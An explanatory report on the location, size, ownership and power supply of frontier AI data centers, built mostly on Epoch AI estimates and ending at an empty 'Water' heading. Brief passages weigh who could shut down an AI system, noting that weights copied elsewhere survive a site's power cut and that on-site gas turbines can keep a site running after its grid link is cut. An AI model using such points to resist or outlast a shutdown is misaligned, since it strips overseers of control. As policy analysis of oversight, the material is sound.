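# Where frontier AI compute is located, and what that means for shutdown, sabotage and oversight

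## What a frontier AI data center is and how outsiders find it

A frontier AI data center is an industrial site where companies build and run the most capable AI systems. It has one or more buildings full of specialized chips, surrounded by electrical and cooling equipment. The largest sites operating in late 2026 can each draw as much electricity as a mid-sized city, and they cost tens of billions of dollars. Most of the known sites are in the United States. Because so much AI computing is now concentrated at so few sites, their locations raise policy questions about who could switch off a dangerous system there, who might attack the buildings, and whose law applies to what happens inside.

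Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry from public sources, treats buildings as one AI data center if they are near each other (as a rule of thumb, less than 10 km apart), share a hardware owner or a facility operator, and run hardware specialized for AI. "Site" here means the same thing.

### Chips, clusters and weights

Most of the chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), a market that the American company Nvidia dominates. Others are custom designs, such as Google's TPUs. A single chip is far too weak for a frontier model, so builders pack dozens into a cabinet called a rack, then network many racks into a cluster so that the chips can work on one job. One site can hold several separate clusters, because its buildings may not be networked together.

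Training is the computation that produces a model by adjusting an enormous set of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. The finished weights fit in a file. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests or carry out tasks. A power cut at one site stops the chips there but doesn't affect copies of the weights stored elsewhere, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model.

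These chips run very hot. One of Nvidia's standard racks holds 72 of them, stands a little over two meters tall and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about as much as 100 American homes, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. A rack in an ordinary data center commonly draws a tenth of that. Fans alone cannot remove so much heat, so a liquid flows through metal plates mounted on the chips and passes the heat on to large machines outdoors, which are the main reason outsiders can find the sites.

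### Megawatts and H100-equivalents

Two measures describe a site's size. IT power is the electrical power the site can supply to its computers, excluding cooling and other overhead. Computing capacity is given in H100-equivalents (H100e), and one H100e is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a chip the AI industry relied on heavily in 2023 and 2024. To convert another chip to H100e, Epoch AI divides that chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, which is 1.979 × 10<sup>15</sup>. Epoch AI uses 8-bit operations because, as far as it knows, most frontier training runs use 8-bit numbers.

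One example is Stargate Abilene in Texas, the flagship of OpenAI's Stargate data center program. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts each of its eight buildings at 103 megawatts (MW) of IT power and about 127,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). Each building holds around 50,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, so one Blackwell chip counts as roughly two and a half H100s. Together, the eight buildings have 824 MW of IT power and 1,019,000 H100e.

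Megawatts do not convert into computing at a fixed rate, though. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* covers a site in Memphis, Tennessee, with mostly older Nvidia chips, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* one in Inner Mongolia that runs on Chinese chips:

| Site | IT power | Computing capacity | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene | 824 MW | 1,019,000 H100e | about 1,240 |
| Colossus 1 | 340 MW | 276,000 H100e | about 810 |
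| Huawei Horinger | 170 MW | 81,000 H100e | about 480 |

The middle row agrees fairly well with an independent figure. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, which is about 770 chips per megawatt.

Some press releases give IT power, while others give total facility power, which includes cooling and lighting. The "1.2 gigawatts" usually given for Abilene is facility power. For another Stargate site, in nearby Shackelford County, the developer reports 1.4 gigawatts of IT power, which Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) converts to about 2 gigawatts in total. Comparing 1.2 with 1.4 would therefore understate the difference between the two sites. Both measures are capacities, and average consumption is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity.

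### Who owns, runs, uses and hosts a site

OpenAI uses the chips at Stargate Abilene but owns neither the chips nor the buildings, though news coverage usually attaches its name to the site. Oracle, a cloud company, owns the chips. Crusoe, a data center developer, is responsible for the buildings. In announcing the first two, Crusoe (2024) described itself as their designer, builder and operator, with investment funds as joint sponsors and a single large tenant on a long lease. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Stargate secures 11.6 billion dollars for mega data center* identifies the tenant as Oracle and the term as 15 years. The host state, meaning the country where the site is, is the United States.

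A data center involves four roles, each with a different kind of control. The building operator controls electricity, cooling and physical access. The chip owner decides who may rent the machines, the user decides what they compute, and the host state can give orders to anyone in its territory. An instruction to "shut down Stargate Abilene" would therefore mean something different to each of them.

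Outsiders also can't tell from an address who uses a data center. Crusoe is constructing two more buildings for Microsoft next to the OpenAI campus, on the same tract of land (O'Brien, 2026, *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want*). The user can also change while the site looks the same. The chips at Colossus 1 belong to SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX. In May 2026 its competitor Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, signed an agreement for the site's computing capacity, which Bloomberg's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026) put at more than 300 MW. Epoch AI examined a satellite image from mid-June and found no major changes since February.

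OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, rent most of their computing, according to Epoch AI, while Google's and Meta's AI divisions presumably rely mostly on chips their parent companies own. Epoch's database names a chip owner for 86 of 96 sites but a user for only 71, and it marks each name "confident", "likely" or "speculative". For one large Chinese site, Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* says only that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, "possibly" owns and uses the chips.

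### How Epoch AI finds and measures a site

There is no complete public register of data centers. Even American energy planners lack consumption figures for individual facilities. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Information is Power* (2026) attributes poor forecasts of grid demand to this gap. Outsiders have to rely on estimates, and Epoch AI has published the most detailed account of its method.

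The search begins with company announcements, news stories, social media posts and other people's databases. For instance, Epoch first learned of Amazon's data centers in Mississippi from the *New York Times*. Its analysts knew only that some were in Madison County, so they searched satellite images of the area and found a large patch of freshly cleared land. They recognized the buildings because they matched an Amazon site already identified in Indiana. Epoch also found Amazon and Microsoft sites by chance while looking for one of Meta's buildings in an Ohio business park.

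From above, a data center can look much like a warehouse, so Epoch looks for a combination of cooling units with fans on top, a row of backup generators along the building, and an electrical substation nearby. It then checks paperwork such as air quality permits, which American builders normally need because diesel generators pollute. The permit application may list every generator, the planned buildings, and the facility's owner.

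Next comes the power estimate. Practically all the electricity that goes into a computer comes out as heat, so the capacity of the cooling equipment indicates how much power the computers can use. Epoch studied the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted a statistical model that predicts a unit's capacity from its type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. The rest is arithmetic:

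IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead corrects for heat from lighting and power supplies. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a facility's total power to its IT power. Unless it has better evidence, Epoch assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon) and 1.4 for everyone else. At a Google building in Omaha, analysts counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each, and the model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, close to the roughly 212 MW calculated from the water flow stated in a permit.

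The last step turns power into computing capacity:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead for the rest of the server and network)

If no company has disclosed the type of chip, Epoch infers it from what the owner was acquiring about three months earlier. For a Google site that opened in early 2026, Epoch assumes Google's own TPUs of that period. When a company discloses the number of chips, Epoch can instead calculate the site's power from that number. It trusts that estimate more than the one from cooling equipment.

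Several kinds of evidence often exist for the same site. At Abilene, six sources gave between 139 and 190 MW of facility power per building, and Epoch settled on 147 MW.

### Where the estimates go wrong

Epoch estimates that 80 percent of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. A site listed at 500 MW could therefore be anywhere from about 360 to 700 MW, and one site in five would be further off than that. The evidence for this accuracy is limited, because Epoch has obtained the true cooling capacity in only two cases. In other cases, it compared its model's results with other estimates. The results were between 77 and 118 percent of the reference values, but Epoch had already tuned the model on the same reference data.

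Misidentifying equipment can cause larger errors than the statistics suggest. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers, which need a different formula, and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious fans outside, so the cooling model does not cover them, though one can house tens of thousands of chips. Even when the power estimate is right, a wrong guess about the chip type makes the computing estimate wrong. Company statements can also be ambiguous. Crusoe (2025) wrote that each Abilene building would operate up to 50,000 "GB200 NVL72s". A GB200 NVL72 is a 72-chip server rack, so this would literally mean 3.6 million chips per building, but Epoch reads such phrases as counts of single chips.

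Dates are even harder to establish, because a finished building may not yet have working chips. In mid-April 2026 Epoch AI counted four of Abilene's buildings as operational. Five days later Oracle posted that 200 MW was running there, which is two buildings' worth, and Epoch AI now dates the third and fourth to late May. So for some weeks the best public estimate for the best-documented site was apparently twice the actual capacity. Epoch AI's current total includes six buildings that Oracle confirmed in September it had delivered, and two more, a quarter of the site's capacity, that Epoch AI extrapolated from the pace of construction.

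Company statements are no more reliable. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examined a site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, where the developer, Khazna, announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. An image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the frame seemed to be only nearing completion in August. In Memphis, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at Colossus 1, where xAI had been offered permits for 15. Images are useful for settling disputes like these, but much less so once a site is running, when parked cars may be the only visible sign of activity. Ordinary satellite photographs cannot show the chips or what they are computing.

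Some sites are not on any list. Epoch's database opened in November 2025 with 13 American sites, which held about 15 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the time. It now covers 99 sites in several countries, with an estimated 46 percent of capacity (90 percent confidence interval 30 to 79). Much of the remaining capacity is probably at unremarkable sites, since Epoch mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024 and has not yet added many below 100 MW.

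Very small sites are harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellites can reliably identify facilities above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100e, if nobody is trying to hide them. At about 1 MW, the cooling units look like those on a hospital or supermarket, and a 100 kW site fits in a 12-meter shipping container. The 10 MW threshold comes from a single open-source test, so an intelligence agency may well be able to detect smaller sites.

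A site like Abilene is about eighty times larger than that limit. In the spring of 2025, about 3,000 people from several firms were working on its construction every day, and its rows of chillers are clearly visible in commercial satellite images. Epoch AI thinks the popular comparison with the Manhattan Project, the secret American program that built the atomic bomb, is a poor one because a project like this is much harder to keep secret. A government that needed to stop an AI system would at least know which buildings to start with, and so would a foreign military that wanted to destroy them.

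## Where the largest AI data centers are

Since 2022, about 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The remaining 18 percent or so has gone to all other countries. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a fictional scenario about the continent's future, assumes Europe's current share is 5 percent.

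Epoch AI calculated the national shares from customs records and domestic production data, so the shares show where chips arrived, which may not be where they are running. An older method adds up the performance of known GPU clusters in each country. In May 2025, Epoch AI reported that this method put the United States' share at about three quarters and China's at 15 percent. The two methods agree well on the United States but less well on China, where outsiders know much less.

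Neither method shows who uses the chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that cloud companies rent out many of the clusters remotely. A company can therefore train a model on another continent without owning any chips there.

### States and regions

The 99 sites in Epoch AI's database have a combined 15.7 gigawatts (GW) of IT power. Including cooling and other overhead, their total capacity is 20.4 GW, nearly twice New York City's peak demand. Texas has 15 of the sites, Ohio and Virginia have 7 each, and Nebraska and Iowa have 4 each.

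Site counts are a poor guide to capacity, because a 50 MW building counts as much as a gigawatt campus. Virginia has seven sites but none of the world's five largest. The two largest are in Tennessee and Indiana, neither of which is among the five states with the most sites. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* is also an uneven sample of the world, because an American site needs roughly 100 MW of planned IT power to qualify, while the threshold abroad is lower.

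The largest foreign cluster of sites that Epoch AI has found is in Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait from Singapore. One of them, DayOne Nusajaya, had an estimated 473 MW of IT power in an autumn version of Epoch's list, which ranked it fifth in the world at the time. Epoch names no owner for the site's chips. A second DayOne site, Kempas, is nearby, and Oracle has chips on the Indonesian island of Batam, also close to Singapore.

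The main project in the Persian Gulf is Stargate UAE, where OpenAI is to use chips owned by the Emirati company G42. In June, Epoch AI expected the site to have about 250,000 H100e by the start of December 2026. Epoch's data also include a site in Sines, Portugal, used by Microsoft. It had about 32,000 H100e in April, or about 3 percent of Colossus 2's capacity at the time of Epoch's autumn list.

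### The five largest sites

The five largest known sites are all in the United States, each in a different state and with a different chip owner. The power and computing estimates below are Epoch AI's latest, and the users listed are from its June data.

| Site | State | Chip owner | Users | IT power | Computing capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | Tennessee | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 H100e |
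| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 818,000 H100e |
| Stargate Abilene | Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 MW | 1,019,000 H100e |
| Meta Prometheus | Ohio | Meta | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 H100e |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | Georgia | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 H100e |

New Carlisle has more power than Abilene but less computing capacity. Amazon equipped it with its own Trainium chips, and the site has about 790 H100e per megawatt, compared with about 1,240 at Abilene.

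The ranking changes quickly. In early November, New Carlisle was the largest site by power and Colossus 2 was second with 946 MW. A month later, the estimate for Colossus 2 was 300 MW higher. Some of the changes come from revised estimates rather than construction. In June, Epoch AI estimated that Prometheus had about 760,000 H100e. By the autumn version of the list, Prometheus had fallen out of the top five, where the fifth site had 637,000. It is now back at 770,000, so the drop was probably a revised estimate and not a removal of chips by Meta.

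The growth in the largest sites' computing capacity is much larger than these revisions. In August 2024, the site with the most capacity was Google's in Papillion, Nebraska, with about 80,000 H100e. Colossus 1 had 200,000 by February 2025, and New Carlisle reached 300,000 that June. Colossus 2 now has about 18 times the capacity Papillion had in August 2024. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives a doubling time of seven months for the computing record and ten months for the power record. Computing capacity doubles faster because newer chips do more computing per watt.

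### Concentration by site and by owner

The five largest sites together have 4,419 MW of IT power, 28 percent of the total that Epoch tracks. Their share of the world total is much smaller, but calculating it requires an estimate of how many AI chips exist.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. Chips take time to install. If the delay is one quarter, about 16 million H100e were running at that point, and if it is two quarters, about 12 million. Total capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to a November analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Eleven months at that rate multiplies the total by about 2.4, which gives these figures for early December 2026:

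Chips sold: 20 million × 2.4 ≈ 48 million H100e

Chips running: 16 million × 2.4 ≈ 38 million H100e

The five largest sites have about 4.85 million H100e. That is 10 percent of the chips sold and 13 percent of the chips running.

The five sites' share depends on the growth rate and the installation delay. Epoch AI earlier estimated that total capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. If that pace had continued through 2026, the world would now have about 60 million H100e, and the five sites would hold 8 percent of it. But growth has slowed, and new capacity now doubles every nine months, according to Epoch AI. A two-quarter installation delay raises the five sites' share of running chips to about 17 percent.

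The sales figures are uncertain by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. They cover only Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, but these five chip designers account for most of the world's capacity.

The five sites have 28 percent of the tracked power, and the tracked sites have an estimated 46 percent of the world's running AI chips. Multiplying the two gives the same answer, 13 percent, assuming that the other tracked sites get about as much computing from each megawatt as the five do. This isn't independent confirmation, because Epoch calculates the 46 percent from the same sales data. Epoch's interval for the 46 percent is 30 to 79 percent, which would put the five sites' share between 8 and 22 percent.

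Ownership is far more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google alone had about a quarter of the world total, the equivalent of 5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Google's own TPUs accounted for almost 4 million of that.

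Google has no site among the five largest. Epoch AI's June data list 13 operating Google sites from Oregon to Ohio, with about 1.7 million H100e in total and at most about 310,000 at any one site. In the third quarter of 2026, Google's supplier Broadcom shipped TPUs with a total capacity of 2 million H100e, more than the capacity of Colossus 2. The world's largest AI data center holds only about 4 percent of the running chips, although five companies control most of them.

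One site can matter much more to a single AI developer. At the end of 2025, xAI (now SpaceXAI) had an estimated 600,000 to 700,000 H100e, about 550,000 of them in the two Colossus data centers in Memphis. Anthropic had 1 million or more, with about 500,000 at New Carlisle, Indiana, according to Epoch AI, so close to half of its computing may have been on one campus. Anthropic has since signed several large contracts elsewhere, including the one for Colossus 1, which makes it less dependent on New Carlisle.

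The five AI developers with the most computing power (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and xAI) probably used less than half of the world's total AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. OpenAI used roughly 10 to 15 percent of the total. Likely users of the rest include smaller developers, companies that run freely downloadable models, and the recommendation systems that choose posts and advertisements. These estimates are less certain than those for chip ownership. Google does not disclose how it divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and other work, so Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* gives a wide range for DeepMind's capacity, from about 1 million to 2.5 million H100e.

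### China

The best-documented large Chinese site is Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. Its capacity of 81,000 H100e is about 5.5 percent of Colossus 2's, down from the 7 percent Epoch AI reported in early November, because the estimate for Colossus 2 has since risen. Horinger had one operational AI building in June 2025 and three by August 2026. Epoch AI expects a fourth to bring it to about 104,000 H100e in late December.

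Alibaba's data center at Zhangbei, northwest of Beijing, is larger than Horinger. It had about 130,000 H100e in January 2026, according to Epoch AI, which is less than a tenth of Colossus 2's compute.

China's total AI computing capacity is less uncertain than its location. Data released at a Chinese industry conference put it at 788 EFLOPS in June 2025, according to *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025). One EFLOPS is 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second, here on 16-bit numbers. An H100 does about 10<sup>15</sup> such operations per second, half its 8-bit rate, so 788 EFLOPS is roughly 800,000 H100s. The market research firm IDC expected 1,037 EFLOPS by the end of that year, or a little over a million H100s. Epoch similarly estimates that China had around 1.2 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, counting chips made in China or legally imported.

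Smuggling adds to that. American export rules bar the sale of the most advanced chips to China without a license, and a black market has developed to evade the rules. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's AI computing capacity and 3 percent of the world's. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would make up most of China's supply.

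Epoch estimated the figure in two ways. The first starts with indictments and investigative reports, which allege that about 282,000 H100e were diverted from legitimate supply chains in 2024 and 2025. Epoch lowered this number to account for false or exaggerated allegations, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling, which gave about 530,000. For the second, Epoch multiplied the number of black-market dealers inside China by the number of chips each one sells, then added an allowance for buyers who bypass dealers. This gave about 700,000.

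The first method relies mainly on two cases, which account for almost 90 percent of the alleged total: an American prosecution of employees of the server maker Supermicro, and press reports about Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations. Epoch also had to guess what share of smuggling is discovered. It chose a median of 25 percent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and allowed for a range of 10 to 80 percent.

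Customs records offer some independent evidence of chip smuggling into China. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion worth of smuggled chips.

The legal supply plus the median smuggling estimate gives China about 1.9 million H100e at the end of 2025, or 9 percent of the chips sold worldwide. This is close to the 10 percent in the import data. Horinger and Zhangbei together have only about 210,000 H100e, so most of China's AI chips must be elsewhere. In charts based on Epoch's data, Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the known Chinese systems as a lower bound and omit China from their chart of planned clusters because too little information is available.

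### What the map leaves out

More than half of the world's AI computing capacity is at sites that Epoch's database does not cover. In September 2026 the database listed 86 sites, which held an estimated 44 percent of the total. The 13 sites added by December raised that share by only two percentage points, because companies were also installing chips at sites outside the database.

Ownership data cannot fill this gap because they do not show where the chips are. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that American cloud companies often build abroad. The 71 percent that the five hyperscalers own therefore includes an unknown number of chips in other countries. Chinese companies can rent computing outside China, which American rules generally allowed as of April 2026, and the Chinese totals above exclude it. Chinese companies thus have access to more computing than China contains, but there is no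 good public estimate of how much more.

The map also doesn't show whether a site trains models, serves users or runs experiments. A site's chips may be divided among several jobs and customers. Colossus 2, for example, has three known users. The arrangements between AI developers and cloud companies are often secret, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. The largest sites are therefore only places where a very large training run could happen.

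### What is expected by 2028

The five largest projects that Epoch tracks are all in the United States. By IT power, Epoch AI ranked them as follows in November 2026:

| Site | State | Projected IT power | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | Wisconsin | 2,263 MW | 2028 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | Indiana | 1,925 MW | 2028 |
| Stargate New Mexico | New Mexico | 1,750 MW | 2028 |
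| Meta Hyperion | Louisiana | 1,632 MW | 2028 |
| Colossus 2 | Tennessee | 1,531 MW | 2027 |

Their combined 9.1 GW would be about twice the power capacity of today's five largest. Computing capacity should grow faster than power, because the new buildings will hold newer chips. In June, Epoch AI projected that Hyperion would have 3.7 million H100e at the start of 2028, two and a half times as much as Colossus 2 has now.

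That would not necessarily make the world's computing more concentrated by site. If total capacity keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, about 108 million H100e will be running by then, and Hyperion's share would be a little over 3 percent, compared with about 4 percent for Colossus 2 today. Hyperion would also fall short of the recent trend. If the largest site's capacity kept doubling every seven months, it would exceed 5 million H100e in early 2028.

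Projections for individual sites are often wrong. In June, Epoch expected a data center in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, developed by QTS, to have about 990,000 H100e by mid-November. Three weeks after that date, it wasn't among the five largest data centers, so its estimated capacity was below 769,000. Prometheus was projected to pass a million in October but hasn't. Colossus 2 is already well above the 1.1 million Epoch projected for July.

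Outside the United States, the biggest change would be in the Gulf. In the June data, Stargate UAE is projected to grow to about 2 million H100e by the start of 2028, which is more than any site has today and eight times the capacity Epoch AI expected there for December 2026. That growth depends on a region at risk of war. In April 2026, Epoch judged that a prolonged crisis in the Strait of Hormuz probably wouldn't derail the worldwide expansion but could disrupt Gulf investment.

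Europe is unlikely to catch up by then. Europe 2031 ends its scenario with an optimistic epilogue in which European governments decide in 2026 to triple the continent's share. Even in that case, most of the additional capacity arrives only in 2030 and 2031, because large data centers take years to build.

The growth of China's AI computing capacity depends mainly on how many chips the country can make or import. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026, and that this figure could fall to around 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory. AI chips need a special type of fast memory, and Chinese factories make little of it. Even if smuggling gave Huawei ten times as much of this memory as China's usable supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's, by Epoch AI's estimate.

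In 2025, IDC forecast that the whole of China would have 2,782 EFLOPS of computing capacity in 2028, as quoted by Tao. That equals about 2.8 million H100s, fewer than Epoch AI projects for Hyperion alone. Large legal imports of Nvidia chips would make the forecast far too low. According to Epoch AI, in April 2026 Nvidia was preparing to export to China its H200, which is more advanced than the chips it had been allowed to sell there.

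## Why they are built there: power, water, fiber, tax and local consent

Developers choose data center sites mostly by ruling places out. They first rule out places where electricity would arrive too late, which eliminates most locations. Water, fiber and taxes narrow the remaining choices, and a county board, a state agency or a court may still reject the site. Real projects rarely follow this order neatly, but it roughly matches how much money is at stake at each step.

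### Power: the date matters more than the price

Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* estimates that the Indiana site had cost $34.5 billion by March 2026, when it reached 910 MW of IT power. With cooling and other overhead, that is a facility of about 1.1 gigawatts. Suppose a similar site costs $35 billion, and its owner writes that off evenly over five years:

$35 billion ÷ 60 months ≈ $583 million per month

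So the owner loses about $580 million for each month the finished site stands idle. Electricity prices matter far less. At 70 percent average use, the site consumes:

1.1 million kW × 8,760 hours × 0.70 ≈ 6.7 billion kWh per year

Each extra cent per kilowatt-hour therefore adds about $67 million a year to the site's electricity bill, and one idle month costs as much as paying that extra cent for more than eight years. At 8.34 cents, the average price Epoch AI uses for American data centers, the annual bill would be about $560 million, slightly less than the loss from one idle month.

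New Carlisle has since expanded, and Epoch AI now puts its cost at $39.3 billion, or $655 million a month over five years. The assumed lifetime affects the monthly figure more than this increase does. Writing off $35 billion over three years gives $970 million a month, and over seven years about $420 million. Lost sales can exceed any of these figures. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*, citing a SpaceX filing, reports that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity at the two Colossus sites.

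The example assumes that the owner has already bought the chips. They account for most of the cost and usually arrive last, so a delay early in construction ties up much less money. But chips sometimes arrive before the buildings are ready. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2025 that the company might have chips in inventory that it couldn't plug in.

Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, built a more complete financial model for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington. It covers construction, equipment, electricity, taxes and revenue over twelve years for a 100 MW site in each of ten countries. An American site of that size is worth about $10 billion over its life. The model gives these losses:

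| Change | Loss in value over the site's life |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| State ends its tax incentives | $338 million |
| Three-month delay | $178 million |
| Moderate tariff on servers | $172 million |
| Hot climate instead of a cool one | $60 million |

The order of the rows is more reliable than the amounts. In the same model, a six-month delay costs $353 million, almost two-thirds as much as a full year, which is hard to explain. Phillips-Robins and colleagues call their conclusions tentative because companies keep much of the relevant data private. Price does matter, since a permanent doubling of the power price costs four-fifths as much as a one-year delay, but a developer should still be willing to pay double for power that arrives a year sooner.

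Differences between countries come mostly from speed. The model assumes that a project takes 22 months from approval to first operation in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. The American figure fits Texas better than California. If American projects took a year longer, the United States would drop from second place to fifth.

Companies quickly take sites where power will soon be available. After OpenAI dropped a plan to expand its Abilene campus to 2.1 GW, Microsoft took the adjacent 900 MW site, according to Epoch AI.

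### Waiting for the grid

A customer that wants hundreds of megawatts must apply to the local utility or grid operator. Engineers then study whether the existing lines, substations and power plants can serve the new load, and what the utility would have to add. Applications have arrived much faster than engineers can study them or utilities can build.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues collected waiting times for grid connections from the International Energy Agency and local reports. In Northern Virginia, the world's best-known data center district, the wait is up to seven years. Waits average three years in California and range from one to three years in the United States as a whole. They can reach seven years in Germany and ten in the Netherlands.

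Getting grid power is slow partly because of hardware. Large transformers, which change the voltage between long-distance lines and customers, take more than two years to arrive in North America, and sometimes five. American companies built an average of 700 miles of new transmission line a year from 2017 to 2021, down from 2,000 a year from 2012 to 2016. New power plants also have to queue for approval. In 2024, the median wait for a plant above 20 MW was thirty months, and it took another thirty-five to begin commercial operation.

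The Texas queue has grown fastest. At the end of 2024, large customers had asked the state's grid operator, ERCOT, for 63 gigawatts. The total reached 226 gigawatts by the following November and 438 gigawatts in June 2026, with almost 90 percent of the latter for data centers (Walton 2026, *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process*). Six weeks later it was an estimated 474 gigawatts (Walton 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*), 23 times the total capacity of all 99 sites in Epoch AI's database.

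Companies will never build most of the proposed projects. Developers often pursue several while intending to build only one, according to Michael Thomas, head of the energy data company Cleanview, in a report summarized by the American Public Power Association. Each "phantom" project still takes up engineers' time and may delay serious ones.

### Building a power plant instead

On-site generation, usually fueled by natural gas, lets a developer avoid the wait for a grid connection. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, this can bring a site into operation a year or more sooner. The industry calls it "behind-the-meter" power because the electricity never passes through the utility's meter.

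Thomas, in *Bypassing the Grid*, counted 59 American data center projects with plans for about 90 gigawatts of on-site generation, more than a quarter of all planned data center capacity in the country. An edition published earlier in 2026 had 46 projects and 56 gigawatts. Cleanview's staff searched permits, company filings and press releases, then checked satellite images to see what builders had actually installed by mid-2026:

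| Status of the power plant | Projects | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 33 | 53.3 GW |
| Permitted | 16 | 32.5 GW |
| Under construction | 6 | 1.1 GW |
| Operating | 4 | 2.0 GW |

Only about 2 percent of the planned capacity was running, and xAI owned three-quarters of that. Thomas expected around 3 gigawatts to be running by the end of 2026 and between 5 and 13 by the end of 2027, depending mostly on permits.

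Other counts also show little on-site gas power running at data centers, but they differ on how much is coming. The research firm BloombergNEF found 2 gigawatts operating worldwide in March 2026 and about 114 gigawatts planned, with almost 90 percent of the projects in the United States, according to Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026). SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, counts only binding equipment orders and found 75 gigawatts' worth, about 20 of them from the second quarter of 2026. These orders are the best evidence that many of the projects are serious, although buyers still need permits to run the turbines.

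The largest and most efficient gas turbines are almost impossible to get, with some deliveries not due until the early 2030s. Developers therefore buy other power equipment, including turbines on truck trailers, piston engines, fuel cells, and rebuilt Boeing 747 engines. Crusoe, the developer of Stargate Abilene, ordered 29 turbines for $1.25 billion from Boom Supersonic, which is developing a passenger jet and had never sold power equipment before.

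Electricity from on-site turbines usually costs more than grid power, so most operators plan to connect to the grid later and keep the turbines as backup. At Meta's data center in El Paso, 813 small gas generators are to supply the site on their own for five years before the local utility connects them to the grid. Power interruptions are less serious for training than for serving customers, because a training run can restart from its last saved state. On-site generation also means that cutting a data center's grid connection may no longer be enough to shut it down.

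To save time, xAI started building Colossus 2 before it had arranged power from the city's utility. It began clearing land beside an existing warehouse in Memphis in late February 2025. In May, the utility was still studying how it might supply the site, and xAI had not yet made a final request. By October, xAI had its first cluster running, with about 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*.

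The company instead bought a former power plant site in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line, and filled it with trailer-mounted gas turbines. Epoch AI suggests that it may have chosen Mississippi for faster approval. The state's environmental regulator had decided that turbines on trailers could run for up to a year without an air permit. The site had 18 turbines in the summer of 2025 and about 59 by mid-May 2026, when their combined capacity was 1.3 gigawatts and Colossus 2 had no utility power. Gaffney reports in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* that by July regulators had counted 69 turbines and the plant could generate about 1.775 gigawatts. That was close to the 2 gigawatts Cleanview had counted for the whole country.

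In April 2026 SpaceX agreed to buy mobile turbines for about $2 billion. Anthropic's payments for the two Colossus sites would cover that cost in less than two months.

### Water

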